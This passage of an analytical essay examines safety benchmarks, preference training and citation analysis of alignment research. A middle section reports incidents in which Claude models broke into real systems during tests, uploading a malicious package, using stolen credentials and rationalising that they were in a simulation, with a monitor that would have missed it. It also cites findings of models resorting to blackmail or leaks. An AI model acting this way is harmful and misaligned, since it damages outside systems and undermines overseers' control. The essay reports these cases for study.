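About half of the benchmarks in the study, including both tests of human preference, tracked capabilities closely. A developer could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind misused BBQ, a test of social bias, by reporting one part of it as a safety result. That part has a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and BBQ includes it only as a comparison for the part that measures bias.

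An alignment gain can be real even if scores correlate with capability. Imagine three models with preference scores of 10, 20 and 30, in order of capability. If the same training adds 30 points to each, the scores become 40, 50 and 60. The correlation with capability is perfect before and after, but every model has improved for a reason unrelated to capability. All the models in the study had received further training, so the correlations could not have revealed a benefit they shared.

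Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They describe a calibration measure that can be useful for comparing techniques on one model, although across models it mostly reflects accuracy. They also mention the norm of holding the model constant when testing a safety method, but object that researchers drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. They add that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

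Ren and colleagues make a strong case against using a chat leaderboard as evidence of safety, but they don't show that preference training has no effect on alignment. Experiments that hold the starting model fixed are better evidence about that effect, though the judge may reward a reply for being longer or more flattering.

Later studies support the warning about leaderboards. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous behaviour, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safer behaviour and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Wang and colleagues found that, among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour).

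How a safety benchmark is scored can affect whether it tracks capability. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions are unsafe. Models' official scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an official score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

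Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of what a safety score should measure. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, yet could rank below it on safety because its abilities make more harm possible. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers work, now ranks leading models for risk separately from their abilities. The risk ranking averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

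### Where matters stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that its products normally use.

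In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

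Anthropic found that the models pursued the assigned task recklessly and reasoned with bias, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

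In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This looks like alignment progress, since there is no reason to think the newer Mythos is less capable. But 30% is still high, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

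Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given it internet access for that test, so a configuration error can't have been the cause.

### What can be attributed to preference training

It is unclear whether preference training caused either the incidents or the later improvement. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning reduced the problem, and it suspects that updated exercises explain much of the progress. Such exercises don't have to involve comparisons between replies, because their scores can come from a program, a written standard or a reward model.

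Companies also change several things at once. A finished chatbot reflects its pretraining data, demonstrations, written principles, preference training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and often separate filters. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding suitable synthetic text to the pretraining data improved alignment and complemented later training, with only a marginal effect on capabilities. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral therefore shows that training choices matter but doesn't identify which ones made the difference.

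The cause of sycophancy is hard to identify for the same reason. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy increased with capability almost as strongly in models with only pretraining (a correlation of −65.6% on the same scale), so preference training can't be the only cause, though it can make the problem worse. Researchers traced the smaller Olmo 3 model's rise in sycophancy to its DPO stage by testing the model before and after that stage.

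The best evidence for preference training comes from similar before-and-after tests, which support the claim that it makes models more helpful and less likely to produce obviously harmful replies, with little or no loss of capability. In nearly all of these tests, however, the judges could recognise a good reply. There is much less evidence that preference training improves behaviour when the judges are easily misled, and the GPT-4o update shows that it can make behaviour worse in such cases.

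## What the citations between these papers record

The argument that dense citation shows a field is maturing assumes that researchers mostly cite earlier papers because they build on them. Reading the citing sentences, or asking the people who wrote them, can test this assumption better than counting citations.

### Counts and rankings

The papers on preference training are among the most cited in machine learning. In Paper Digest's March 2026 ranking (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026), SimPO is fifth among the 2024 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues, is first for 2022, and DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, is second for 2023. ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, is fourth among the 2024 papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Despite their high ranks, neither SimPO nor ORPO has reliably beaten a well-tuned DPO.

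The ranking combines citations in research papers with citations in granted patents, so commercial interest can directly raise a paper's position. It compares each paper only with others from the same conference and year.

Raw citation counts are also hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues' study of company research put citations of the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) at about 13,000, while an undated catalogue entry for the same paper gives 4,260. Indexes cover different documents, and only some combine citations of a preprint with those of the published version. Two counts are comparable only if they come from the same index at about the same time.

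Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for research papers, marks a citation as "highly influential" when a machine-learning model classifies the cited paper as having had a significant impact on the citing one. Its help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, cites a 2015 paper for the approach.

For *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (2015), Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni had an expert label 465 citations between papers on language processing. A citation counted as important if the newer paper used or extended the older one, and as incidental if it only discussed the older one as related work or compared results with it. Only 14.6% of the citations were important.

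Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a classifier to make the same distinction. Its inputs included how often the newer paper mentions the older one, in which sections, whether the two share an author, and whether phrases such as "we follow" appear nearby. At a setting that caught 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations it flagged were important. In a set of 1,000 citations with 146 important ones, it would flag about 202, of which 131 would be important and 71 incidental. Semantic Scholar may have improved the model since then, but its counts of highly influential citations are still estimates.

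Two of the classifier's clues could make it overrate the importance of citations between preference-training papers. The most informative single clue was the number of mentions in each section, and a paper that uses DPO only as a baseline may still mention it dozens of times. Shared authorship also counts in favour of importance. Paul Christiano co-wrote the first four RLHF papers, so the classifier would be more likely to label the citations among them important, regardless of how much the later papers drew on the earlier ones.

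### What citations are for

A citation's function is the purpose it serves in the citing paper. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (2018), sorted 1,969 citations in language-processing papers by function. They counted each mention separately, so one paper could cite another for several purposes. Two trained annotators labelled every mention.

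The published study has six classes. Its 2016 preprint, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, divides one of them in two, separating researchers who continue their own work from those who extend someone else's. These are the preprint's figures, with examples from preference training:

| Function | Citations | Share | Example from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
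| Background | 1,021 | 51.9% | Meng and colleagues describe DPO as widely used |
| Use | 365 | 18.5% | The Tülu 2 team adopts Zephyr's data and settings |
| Comparison or contrast | 344 | 17.5% | Meng and colleagues test SimPO against eight earlier methods |
| Motivation | 98 | 5.0% | The InstructGPT paper cites evidence that language models write toxic text |
| Future work | 68 | 3.5% | Ziegler and colleagues name debate as a possible next step |
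| Continuation by the same authors | 51 | 2.6% | Stiennon, Ziegler and others return to summarisation in 2020 |
| Extension of others' work | 22 | 1.1% | Meng and colleagues change DPO's loss |

Technical building covers the use, continuation and extension classes, which together make up 22% of the labelled citations. Most of these are use, which can be as routine as running someone else's software. About one citation in 90 extends another group's work, the activity that "building on earlier research" most readily suggests.

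Even that figure is probably too high. Jurgens and colleagues labelled 1,436 citations from 52 randomly chosen papers, then added 533 that they found by searching for words typical of the rarer functions. They wanted to give their classifier enough examples of those functions, but adding them inflates those functions' share of the total. If all 22 extensions had come from the random papers, they would still be only 1.5% of the citations there.

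The papers are also old. They come from an archive of nearly forty years of work on language processing, almost all of which predates the language models that preference training is used on. Researchers now share code and trained models much more freely and test more methods against one another, so citations for use and for comparison should both be more common. The shares in the table are therefore a poor estimate for papers on DPO, but they are a good reason not to assume that a paper typically builds on the technical work it cites.

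Older studies in other fields found different proportions. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (Iqbal, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1975 study of physics papers that classed 40% of citations as mere acknowledgements. In a 1983 study, researchers considered only a third of the sources they had cited to be important. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Jurgens and colleagues, because the categories differ.

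A large literature has too many citations to label by hand, and programs that label them automatically make many mistakes. Jurgens and colleagues applied their classifier to 134,127 citations. In testing, its average score across the six functions was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing "background" would score 0.09.

One of its typical mistakes involved a paper that presented a new dataset linking German nouns to ImageNet, a large image database. The sentence citing ImageNet only described it, so the citation looked like background, but the previous sentence showed that the new dataset depended on ImageNet. Papers on preference training often have the same structure, explaining DPO in one sentence and describing a change to its loss in another, perhaps pages later.

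### Citations of famous papers

These figures are averages, but InstructGPT and DPO are unusually famous papers. A large survey found that citations of famous papers are generally more meaningful than most, even though one might expect people to cite them out of habit.

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked researchers about particular papers they had cited. According to one of the team, writing in Social Science Space (2022), they surveyed nearly 10,000 authors and found that most citations did not reflect influence. Citations of highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect it, the University of Michigan School of Information reports. Researchers had also discovered these papers earlier in their projects, when a paper has more chance to affect their work.

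This is good evidence against dismissing InstructGPT's citations as ritual. If, for illustration, 20% of citations to obscure papers reflected influence, the figure for famous ones would be 40–60%. But influence includes more than building on a paper's methods. Someone who decides to study chatbots after reading about InstructGPT has been influenced by it, even if their work uses nothing from its design. The survey also relies on researchers' own accounts of what influenced them, which may be incomplete.

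### One paper in several roles

Valenzuela and colleagues collected sentences that cite a 2002 paper by Michael Collins on training language-processing programs with an algorithm called the perceptron. One researcher listed the paper as related work, another used its method as a baseline ("Online baselines include Top-1 Perceptron"), a third adopted its definition ("we follow the definition of Collins perceptron"), and a fourth built a new method as "an extension of Collins's perceptron-based method". A citation network would show all four citations as the same kind of line between two papers.

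Papers cite InstructGPT for a similar range of reasons. Lambert and Timbers treat it as the source of the three-stage recipe from which later recipes developed. Gao and colleagues used a reward model from the project to stand in for human judges. Anthropic's paper on its first RLHF assistant cites InstructGPT mainly for comparison. DPO modifies the procedure that InstructGPT made standard.

A single paper can also refer to the same earlier work for several reasons. In their abstract, Rafailov and colleagues motivate replacing RLHF by calling it "a complex and often unstable procedure". They then derive their method from RLHF's objective, and finally use RLHF as a baseline, reporting that DPO "matches or exceeds RLHF's ability to control sentiment".

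The later papers treat DPO in much the same way. Meng and colleagues introduce it as "a widely used offline preference optimization algorithm" and then offer SimPO as "a simpler yet more effective approach". In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues also try to explain why DPO works. They attribute part of its success to the fact that it belongs to a family of loss functions that reflect human biases, such as a stronger reaction to losses than to gains, and then try to improve on it by designing another member of that family.

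SimPO descends from DPO, but in a citation network its link to DPO looks exactly the same as its links to most of its eight baselines.

### Chains and stars

The difference matters most when many papers modify the same original. Imagine a literature made up of DPO and 20 variants, published one after another, in which every paper cites all the earlier ones. The first variant cites one paper, the second cites two, and the last cites 20. That makes

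$$1+2+\dots+20=\frac{21\times 20}{2}=210$$

links, which is every link possible, so the citation density is 1. Someone could start at the newest variant and follow citations back through every other paper to DPO, a path of 20 steps. On a citation map, this literature looks as cumulative as any could be.

Suppose that each variant modifies only DPO and cites the others as background or baselines. Then only 20 of the 210 links show one method building on another. If we keep only those 20, the network is a star with DPO at the centre. Its density falls to 20/210, or about 0.10, and its longest path is a single step.

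The variants could also form a chain with the same citations, each modifying the one before it. There are again 20 technical links, but the last method is the result of 20 successive changes. Between these extremes, the variants could form several shorter lines of work.

| Links counted | Number | Density | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 210 | 1.00 | 20 steps |
| Technical building, if every variant modifies DPO | 20 | 0.10 | 1 step |
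| Technical building, if the variants form four lines of five | 20 | 0.10 | 5 steps |
| Technical building, if each variant modifies the previous one | 20 | 0.10 | 20 steps |

So removing the background citations and baselines doesn't rescue density as a measure. Whenever each paper after the first modifies exactly one earlier paper, the density of technical links among $n$ papers is

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n}$$

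whether they form a star, a chain or something in between. With 200 variants instead of 20, it would be about 0.01 in every case. The length of the longest path does distinguish them, but measuring it requires someone to work out which earlier paper each method came from.

If the fifth variant rested on a mistake, the 15 later methods in a chain would all inherit it, and researchers would have to check each one. In a star, the other variants build on DPO rather than on one another, so their methods wouldn't change, but comparisons that used the faulty variant as a baseline would need correcting. A mistake in DPO itself could undermine all 20 variants in either network.

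A star-shaped citation pattern can still be useful. Twenty groups may each try a different repair because nobody knows in advance which will work, and a good one can start a chain of later papers.

### The shape of the preference-training literature

Much of the work on DPO variants responds to DPO itself rather than to other variants. *TIS-DPO* is a typical example. In it, Liu, Bai and colleagues object that DPO's derivation treats a whole reply as one choice and so ignores the fact that some tokens matter more than others. Their remedy works at the level of tokens.

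Some branches extend more than one step from DPO. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, for example, took a second step by applying KTO's approach to models that generate images. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, needs only a yes-or-no judgement of each image, and they used it to train a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The work before DPO was closer to a chain, running from Christiano and colleagues through Ziegler and colleagues to Stiennon and colleagues. DPO then reused the summarisation comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. With KTO and then Diffusion-KTO, the chain runs five steps from the 2017 work on robots and Atari games.

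The path's exact length depends on what counts as a component. If methods count but data doesn't, DPO connects instead to Ziegler and colleagues, for the objective with its KL penalty, and the path has four steps.

Similar components don't always show that one paper drew on another, either. SimPO's target margin had appeared in IPO and its averaging over length in RRHF, but SimPO could have borrowed these ideas or arrived at them independently. If it borrowed both, it combines three lines of work and is better evidence of cumulative research than a paper that builds only on DPO. If it arrived at both independently, its only technical link among these papers is to DPO.

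## Whether dense citation shows that a field is mature

For more than fifty years, people who study science have looked in citations for signs that a field is mature. Their work somewhat supports the idea that citations reflect how much researchers agree, but it gives much less support for using citation density as the measure.

### The case for reading maturity from citations

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that a field matures when it acquires a paradigm, an earlier achievement that gives researchers a common set of theories, methods and questions. Newton's *Principia* did this for classical physics. Once researchers agree on the basics, they can stop defending them and look for new results. In *Why the social sciences won't become high-consensus, rapid-discovery science* (1994), the sociologist Randall Collins used the term "rapid discovery science" for fields that combine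 such consensus with fast progress.

According to Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Kuhn thought that consensus made rapid discovery possible, while Collins thought that consensus and rapid discovery encouraged each other. In Collins's account, new technology lets scientists observe new phenomena, and they argue less about old claims because they earn more credit for new findings. Collins also expected fields with rapid discovery to develop genealogies of methods that continually improve on one another.

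Preference training looks like a genealogy of this kind, at least from the first RLHF experiments to DPO. But if researchers stop arguing because new work earns more credit, they may leave old questions open, as RLHF researchers did with the value of the KL penalty. A citation network wouldn't show that those questions were still open.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed one of the earliest measures in 1970. Price's index is the share of a paper's references published in the five years before it. If a paper has 40 references and 30 are that recent, its index is 0.75. A high value is supposed to mean that researchers settle questions quickly and then build on the answers.

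Papers on preference training would score very high on Price's index, the share of references less than five years old, but so would papers in any fast-growing field. Suppose authors picked their references at random from everything published so far. In a literature that grows by 5% a year, about 22% of the references would be less than five years old. In one that grows 20-fold every five years, roughly as output on two alignment platforms did between 2017 and 2022, 95% would be. According to Evans and colleagues, a 1976 study by Cole, Cole and Dietrich found that differences in growth explained Price's own results.

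Better evidence comes from natural language processing, the field most preference-training papers belong to. Jurgens and colleagues reasoned that as consensus in a field grew, researchers would have less to defend and so would use fewer citations to compare their work with other people's. The remaining comparisons, along with citations for methods and data, would concentrate on a few accepted benchmarks.

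Between 1980 and the mid-2010s, the share of citations used for comparison fell steadily (its correlation with the year was −0.899), and the share used for methods and data rose. In 1991, papers on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) cited a scattered group of earlier papers for comparison, none of which received more than three citations that year. By 2000, most comparisons were with a small core of papers. Papers that cited a lot of earlier work for its methods or data tended to receive more citations over the next five years.

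Publishing rules can affect these figures too. The share of citations unrelated to methods rose slightly between 2009 and 2011, when the field's main conferences removed their limits on references. The classifier that labeled the citations also makes many mistakes, although random mistakes would be more likely to hide a trend than to create one.

By the same standards, the literature on DPO variants shows mixed signs of maturity. Nearly every paper compares its method with DPO, which has become an accepted benchmark. But authors still feel they have to beat many other rivals (eight, in SimPO's case), because nobody has settled which variant is best. Citation density doesn't distinguish citations of an accepted benchmark from citations of competing methods.

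### Shared references in hard and soft sciences

*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) is the broadest test of citation patterns as a sign of consensus. It tests an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte, that the sciences run from hard to soft, from physics through biology to the social sciences, and that researchers find it harder to agree as their subjects become more complex.

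Fanelli and Glänzel collected 28,893 papers in 12 disciplines from the beginning of 2012. They measured features that earlier researchers had linked to consensus, such as the number of authors, the length of the paper, and the age and variety of its references. On nearly every measure, biology came between the physical and social sciences, as the hierarchy predicts. Price's index showed the same order, but it was among the weakest predictors when they combined all the measures.

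They considered shared references perhaps the most direct sign of consensus. They linked two papers whenever both cited the same earlier work. The papers had come out almost simultaneously, so their authors had little chance to copy references from one another, and any overlap probably reflected a common background.

Networks of shared references were less dense in the harder sciences. Papers in the physical sciences shared references with fewer other papers than those in the social sciences did, but had more references in common with each. Fanelli and Glänzel had predicted this because they expected researchers in harder sciences to gather around separate, clearly defined problems.

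Density can mislead here. In a network of 12 papers, three on each of four problems, the papers on each problem might share ten references with one another and none with the rest. The network would then have only 12 of its 66 possible links, a density of 0.18. But if the 12 papers had nothing in common except a citation to one famous textbook, all 66 links would exist and the density would be 1. InstructGPT could easily have the same effect as the textbook, because researchers on very different topics cite it.

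This doesn't prove that hard sciences are also less dense in the ordinary sense, where a link means that one paper cites another, because Fanelli and Glänzel measured only shared references. They also restricted their test to disciplines that do mostly basic research, because that is where the hierarchy's predictions apply. Preference training is applied research, whose papers mostly describe ways to build something. Even within the sample, some of the odd results came from disciplines that mix basic and applied research, which Fanelli and Glänzel thought might have affected the comparisons. For example, references in psychology and psychiatry formed a less coherent network than those in economics and business, the reverse of what the hierarchy implies.

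Consensus may also be invisible in new research. In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole found clear agreement in the material that disciplines put in their undergraduate textbooks, but in citations and peer reviews of new work he found few differences between the disciplines usually considered hard and soft. Nearly all writing about preference training is new work in this sense.

Evans and colleagues tried to measure consensus and rapid discovery without citations, by analysing the words in the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from eight disciplines. Consensus should concentrate a discipline's language in a few key terms, and rapid discovery should make many of the other terms drop out of use from one period to the next. These measures separated the natural from the social sciences fairly consistently. Researchers could apply them to alignment research, but a popular product can also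 concentrate a field's vocabulary. For example, half the abstracts in a year could mention ChatGPT because researchers are studying it, even if they don't agree about it.

### Famous names, critics and funders

A dense citation network can form for reasons that have little to do with settled knowledge. For example, researchers use famous papers as labels. Hargens (2000), in *Using the literature*, compared citation networks from several disciplines and found that researchers cite foundational papers disproportionately when those papers stand for a general approach. Someone who writes that a chatbot "was trained with RLHF" may cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on robots and Atari games without using anything specific from it. If everybody does this, almost every later paper will cite the early ones. That reflects some consensus, but only about what to call the method and whom to credit.

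Another approach is to ignore the total number of links and look at how the network divides. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, studied literatures on specific disputed questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and treated weakening divisions as a sign of growing consensus. The usual measure of division is modularity. For a network with $L$ links, it is

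$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{L}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of links inside cluster $c$ and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its papers. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the cluster by chance.

Suppose two camps have five papers each. Every possible citation exists within each camp, for a total of 20 links, and one citation links the two camps. Modularity is then $20/21-1/2$, or 0.45. If nine more citations link the camps, modularity falls to $20/30-1/2$, or 0.17, and density rises from 0.47 to 0.67. In this example, both measures suggest that the camps are coming together.

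But all nine of the new citations could be attacks. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) made this objection in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, and showed that a small proportion of critical citations is enough to change which clusters the method finds. They also argued that the clusters are mostly specialised subfields, not opposing camps. In research on smoking, for instance, some clusters corresponded to particular kinds of cancer. People who study breast cancer may rarely cite people who study lung cancer, but this doesn't mean they disagree.

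In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for. They had wanted to judge how contested a literature was without relying on experts, and sorting citations into friendly and hostile ones would require experts. They also pointed to the variety of patterns their method had revealed. Research on climate change moved in a spiral, with recent answers quickly raising questions in new areas. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, and research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

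The reply is strongest for a huge literature on a politically charged question, where people may accuse any expert of taking sides. It is less convincing for preference training. There are a few dozen central papers, so someone can read them, and much of the disagreement is explicit. Most papers on DPO variants cite DPO partly to explain what is wrong with it. Chandna and colleagues cited a well-known study of misled evaluators to argue that it had a serious flaw, and that citation makes the network denser.

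Shwed and Bearman did not intend their method for whole disciplines, where they regard some "benign contestation" as normal. In preference training, it would suit a particular claim, such as "DPO works as well as PPO", better than alignment research in general.

Even when a field's history is well known, a change in modularity can be hard to interpret. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity in research on the journal impact factor fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s, and interprets this as a sign that the field was consolidating. Two standard reference books came out at about the same time, which is consistent with that interpretation. But *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two leading HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, a period of rapid progress against the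 disease. More specialised research would produce that result, and so would research divided into separate problems, as Fanelli and Glänzel found in the physical sciences.

Funding can also affect a network. *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* tracked collaborations among researchers funded by a programme on microbes in buildings and among a comparison group. Both groups became better connected over time, but the funded one did so faster and more thoroughly. It ended with fewer than five separate components, while the comparison group levelled off at 15 to 20. The funded researchers may have learned more as a result, but the network alone can't show that. Companies that pay for work on a profitable method could connect researchers in the same way.

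### Networks in AI safety research

Researchers have published very little of this kind about AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the division between AI safety, which they associate with technical guarantees and long-term risks, and AI ethics, which they associate with fairness and immediate harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to narrow these down to 6,442 relevant papers.

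Roytburg and Miller mainly found that 83.1% of co-authorship links join people on the same side of the divide, a measure they call "homophily". They used co-authorships rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive one another's work. In a second network, where papers are linked if they have an author in common, the figure is 71.2%.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is real. With two groups of roughly equal size, random links would join people on the same side only about half the time, and Roytburg and Miller's statistical tests confirmed that chance couldn't explain the result. Their claim that contact between the sides depends on a small elite is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still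 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller show that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. The two groups might still use each other's methods, and Roytburg and Miller say they measured social and institutional separation, not a complete lack of intellectual exchange. Their study also does not isolate preference training. It excludes preprints and company reports, so it misses Anthropic's two main papers from 2022.

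Mature fields also need a way to check results before others rely on them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, four of them about RLHF. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%. The full study will cover at least 30 papers. If none of 30 cited such a check, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

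Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of those four was about RLHF. Only one person coded the papers, so we can't yet tell whether someone else would have reached the same judgements.

The zero for independent verification looks worse than it is, because a paper can't cite a check done after its publication. The original DPO paper would probably fail this test, although several groups have since compared DPO with other methods. To measure verification fairly, researchers would have to search for later attempts to repeat each important result.

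### Four checks on a density figure

Suppose someone reports that a set of alignment papers has a citation density of 0.8. Four checks would help to interpret this figure. The table shows what results to expect if researchers are accumulating alignment knowledge, and what to expect instead if commercial usefulness is the main reason for the dense citation.

| Check | Accumulating alignment knowledge | Commercial usefulness |
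|---|---|---|
| Keep only citations that mark use or extension | Long chains of methods remain, and the borrowed parts help with oversight or control | Chains may remain, but the borrowed parts mostly make training cheaper or products better |
| Test successive methods for cumulative gains | Later methods behave better even where judges are easily misled | Later methods cost less or please users more, with little other gain |
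| Recompute without preference training | The other branches are about as dense | The other branches are much less dense |
| Compare branches of unequal commercial value | Branches that companies have little use for show as much technical building | Technical building increases with commercial value |

No published study appears to have run all four on preference training, though parts of the second exist.

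For the first check, two people could read and label all the links in a few days, since a set of 21 papers has at most 210. Automatic labelling is much faster, but existing classifiers mix up citation functions too often to be trusted with so few links. Researchers should also report the length of the longest chain, because a chain of methods and a star can have the same density. They would have to record what each borrowed component does too, since papers could build on earlier methods under either explanation.

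For the second check, researchers would train the same starting model with each method, using the same data where possible and an equal amount of tuning. Li and Gorbatovski and colleagues did roughly this for DPO and its variants and found little cumulative gain. But their tests covered mathematics, chat and summarisation, which companies care about at least as much as alignment researchers do. A fuller version would include RLHF with PPO and constitutional AI, as well as questions that the researchers can answer but the judges can't, so that the researchers could catch a model winning approval with a wrong answer. Cumulative gains on such a test would be the most direct evidence of maturity, and more useful than a citation count to a funder trying to place the field on an S-shaped curve.

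The third check tests whether a figure for preference training describes alignment research as a whole. Suppose a list of 20 landmark papers has ten on preference training and ten on other alignment topics. Within the first group, 36 of the 45 possible citation links exist, compared with 9 of 45 within the second and 30 of 100 between the two. The density of the whole list is 75/190, or 0.39. Without the preference-training papers, it is 9/45, or 0.20.

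A drop like that would show that preference training accounted for much of the density, but not that commerce was the reason. The ten other papers might cover five unrelated problems, each with its own small literature, as in the harder sciences that Fanelli and Glänzel studied. It would be fairer to calculate the density within each branch and compare branches of similar size and age. Researchers should also choose the papers by topic, because a map that groups papers by their citations, like Toner and Acharya's, will make every group look dense.

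The fourth check is the hardest because branches that differ in commercial value usually differ in other ways too. DPO and debate, for example, differ in how many resources researchers need to study them. Most of the existing evidence is counts of papers, which don't show how much the papers build on one another.

Timing might help separate the effect of commercial value from that of easier experiments. Researchers could compare how much papers built technically on earlier ones before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, both in preference training and in a branch without a successful product. The chain of work from robots to summaries to InstructGPT was complete before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the DPO variants, which build directly on one original paper, came afterwards. Commercial success may therefore have added many papers without making the chains much longer. But DPO also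 made experiments far easier to run in 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's release, and that could have had the same effect.
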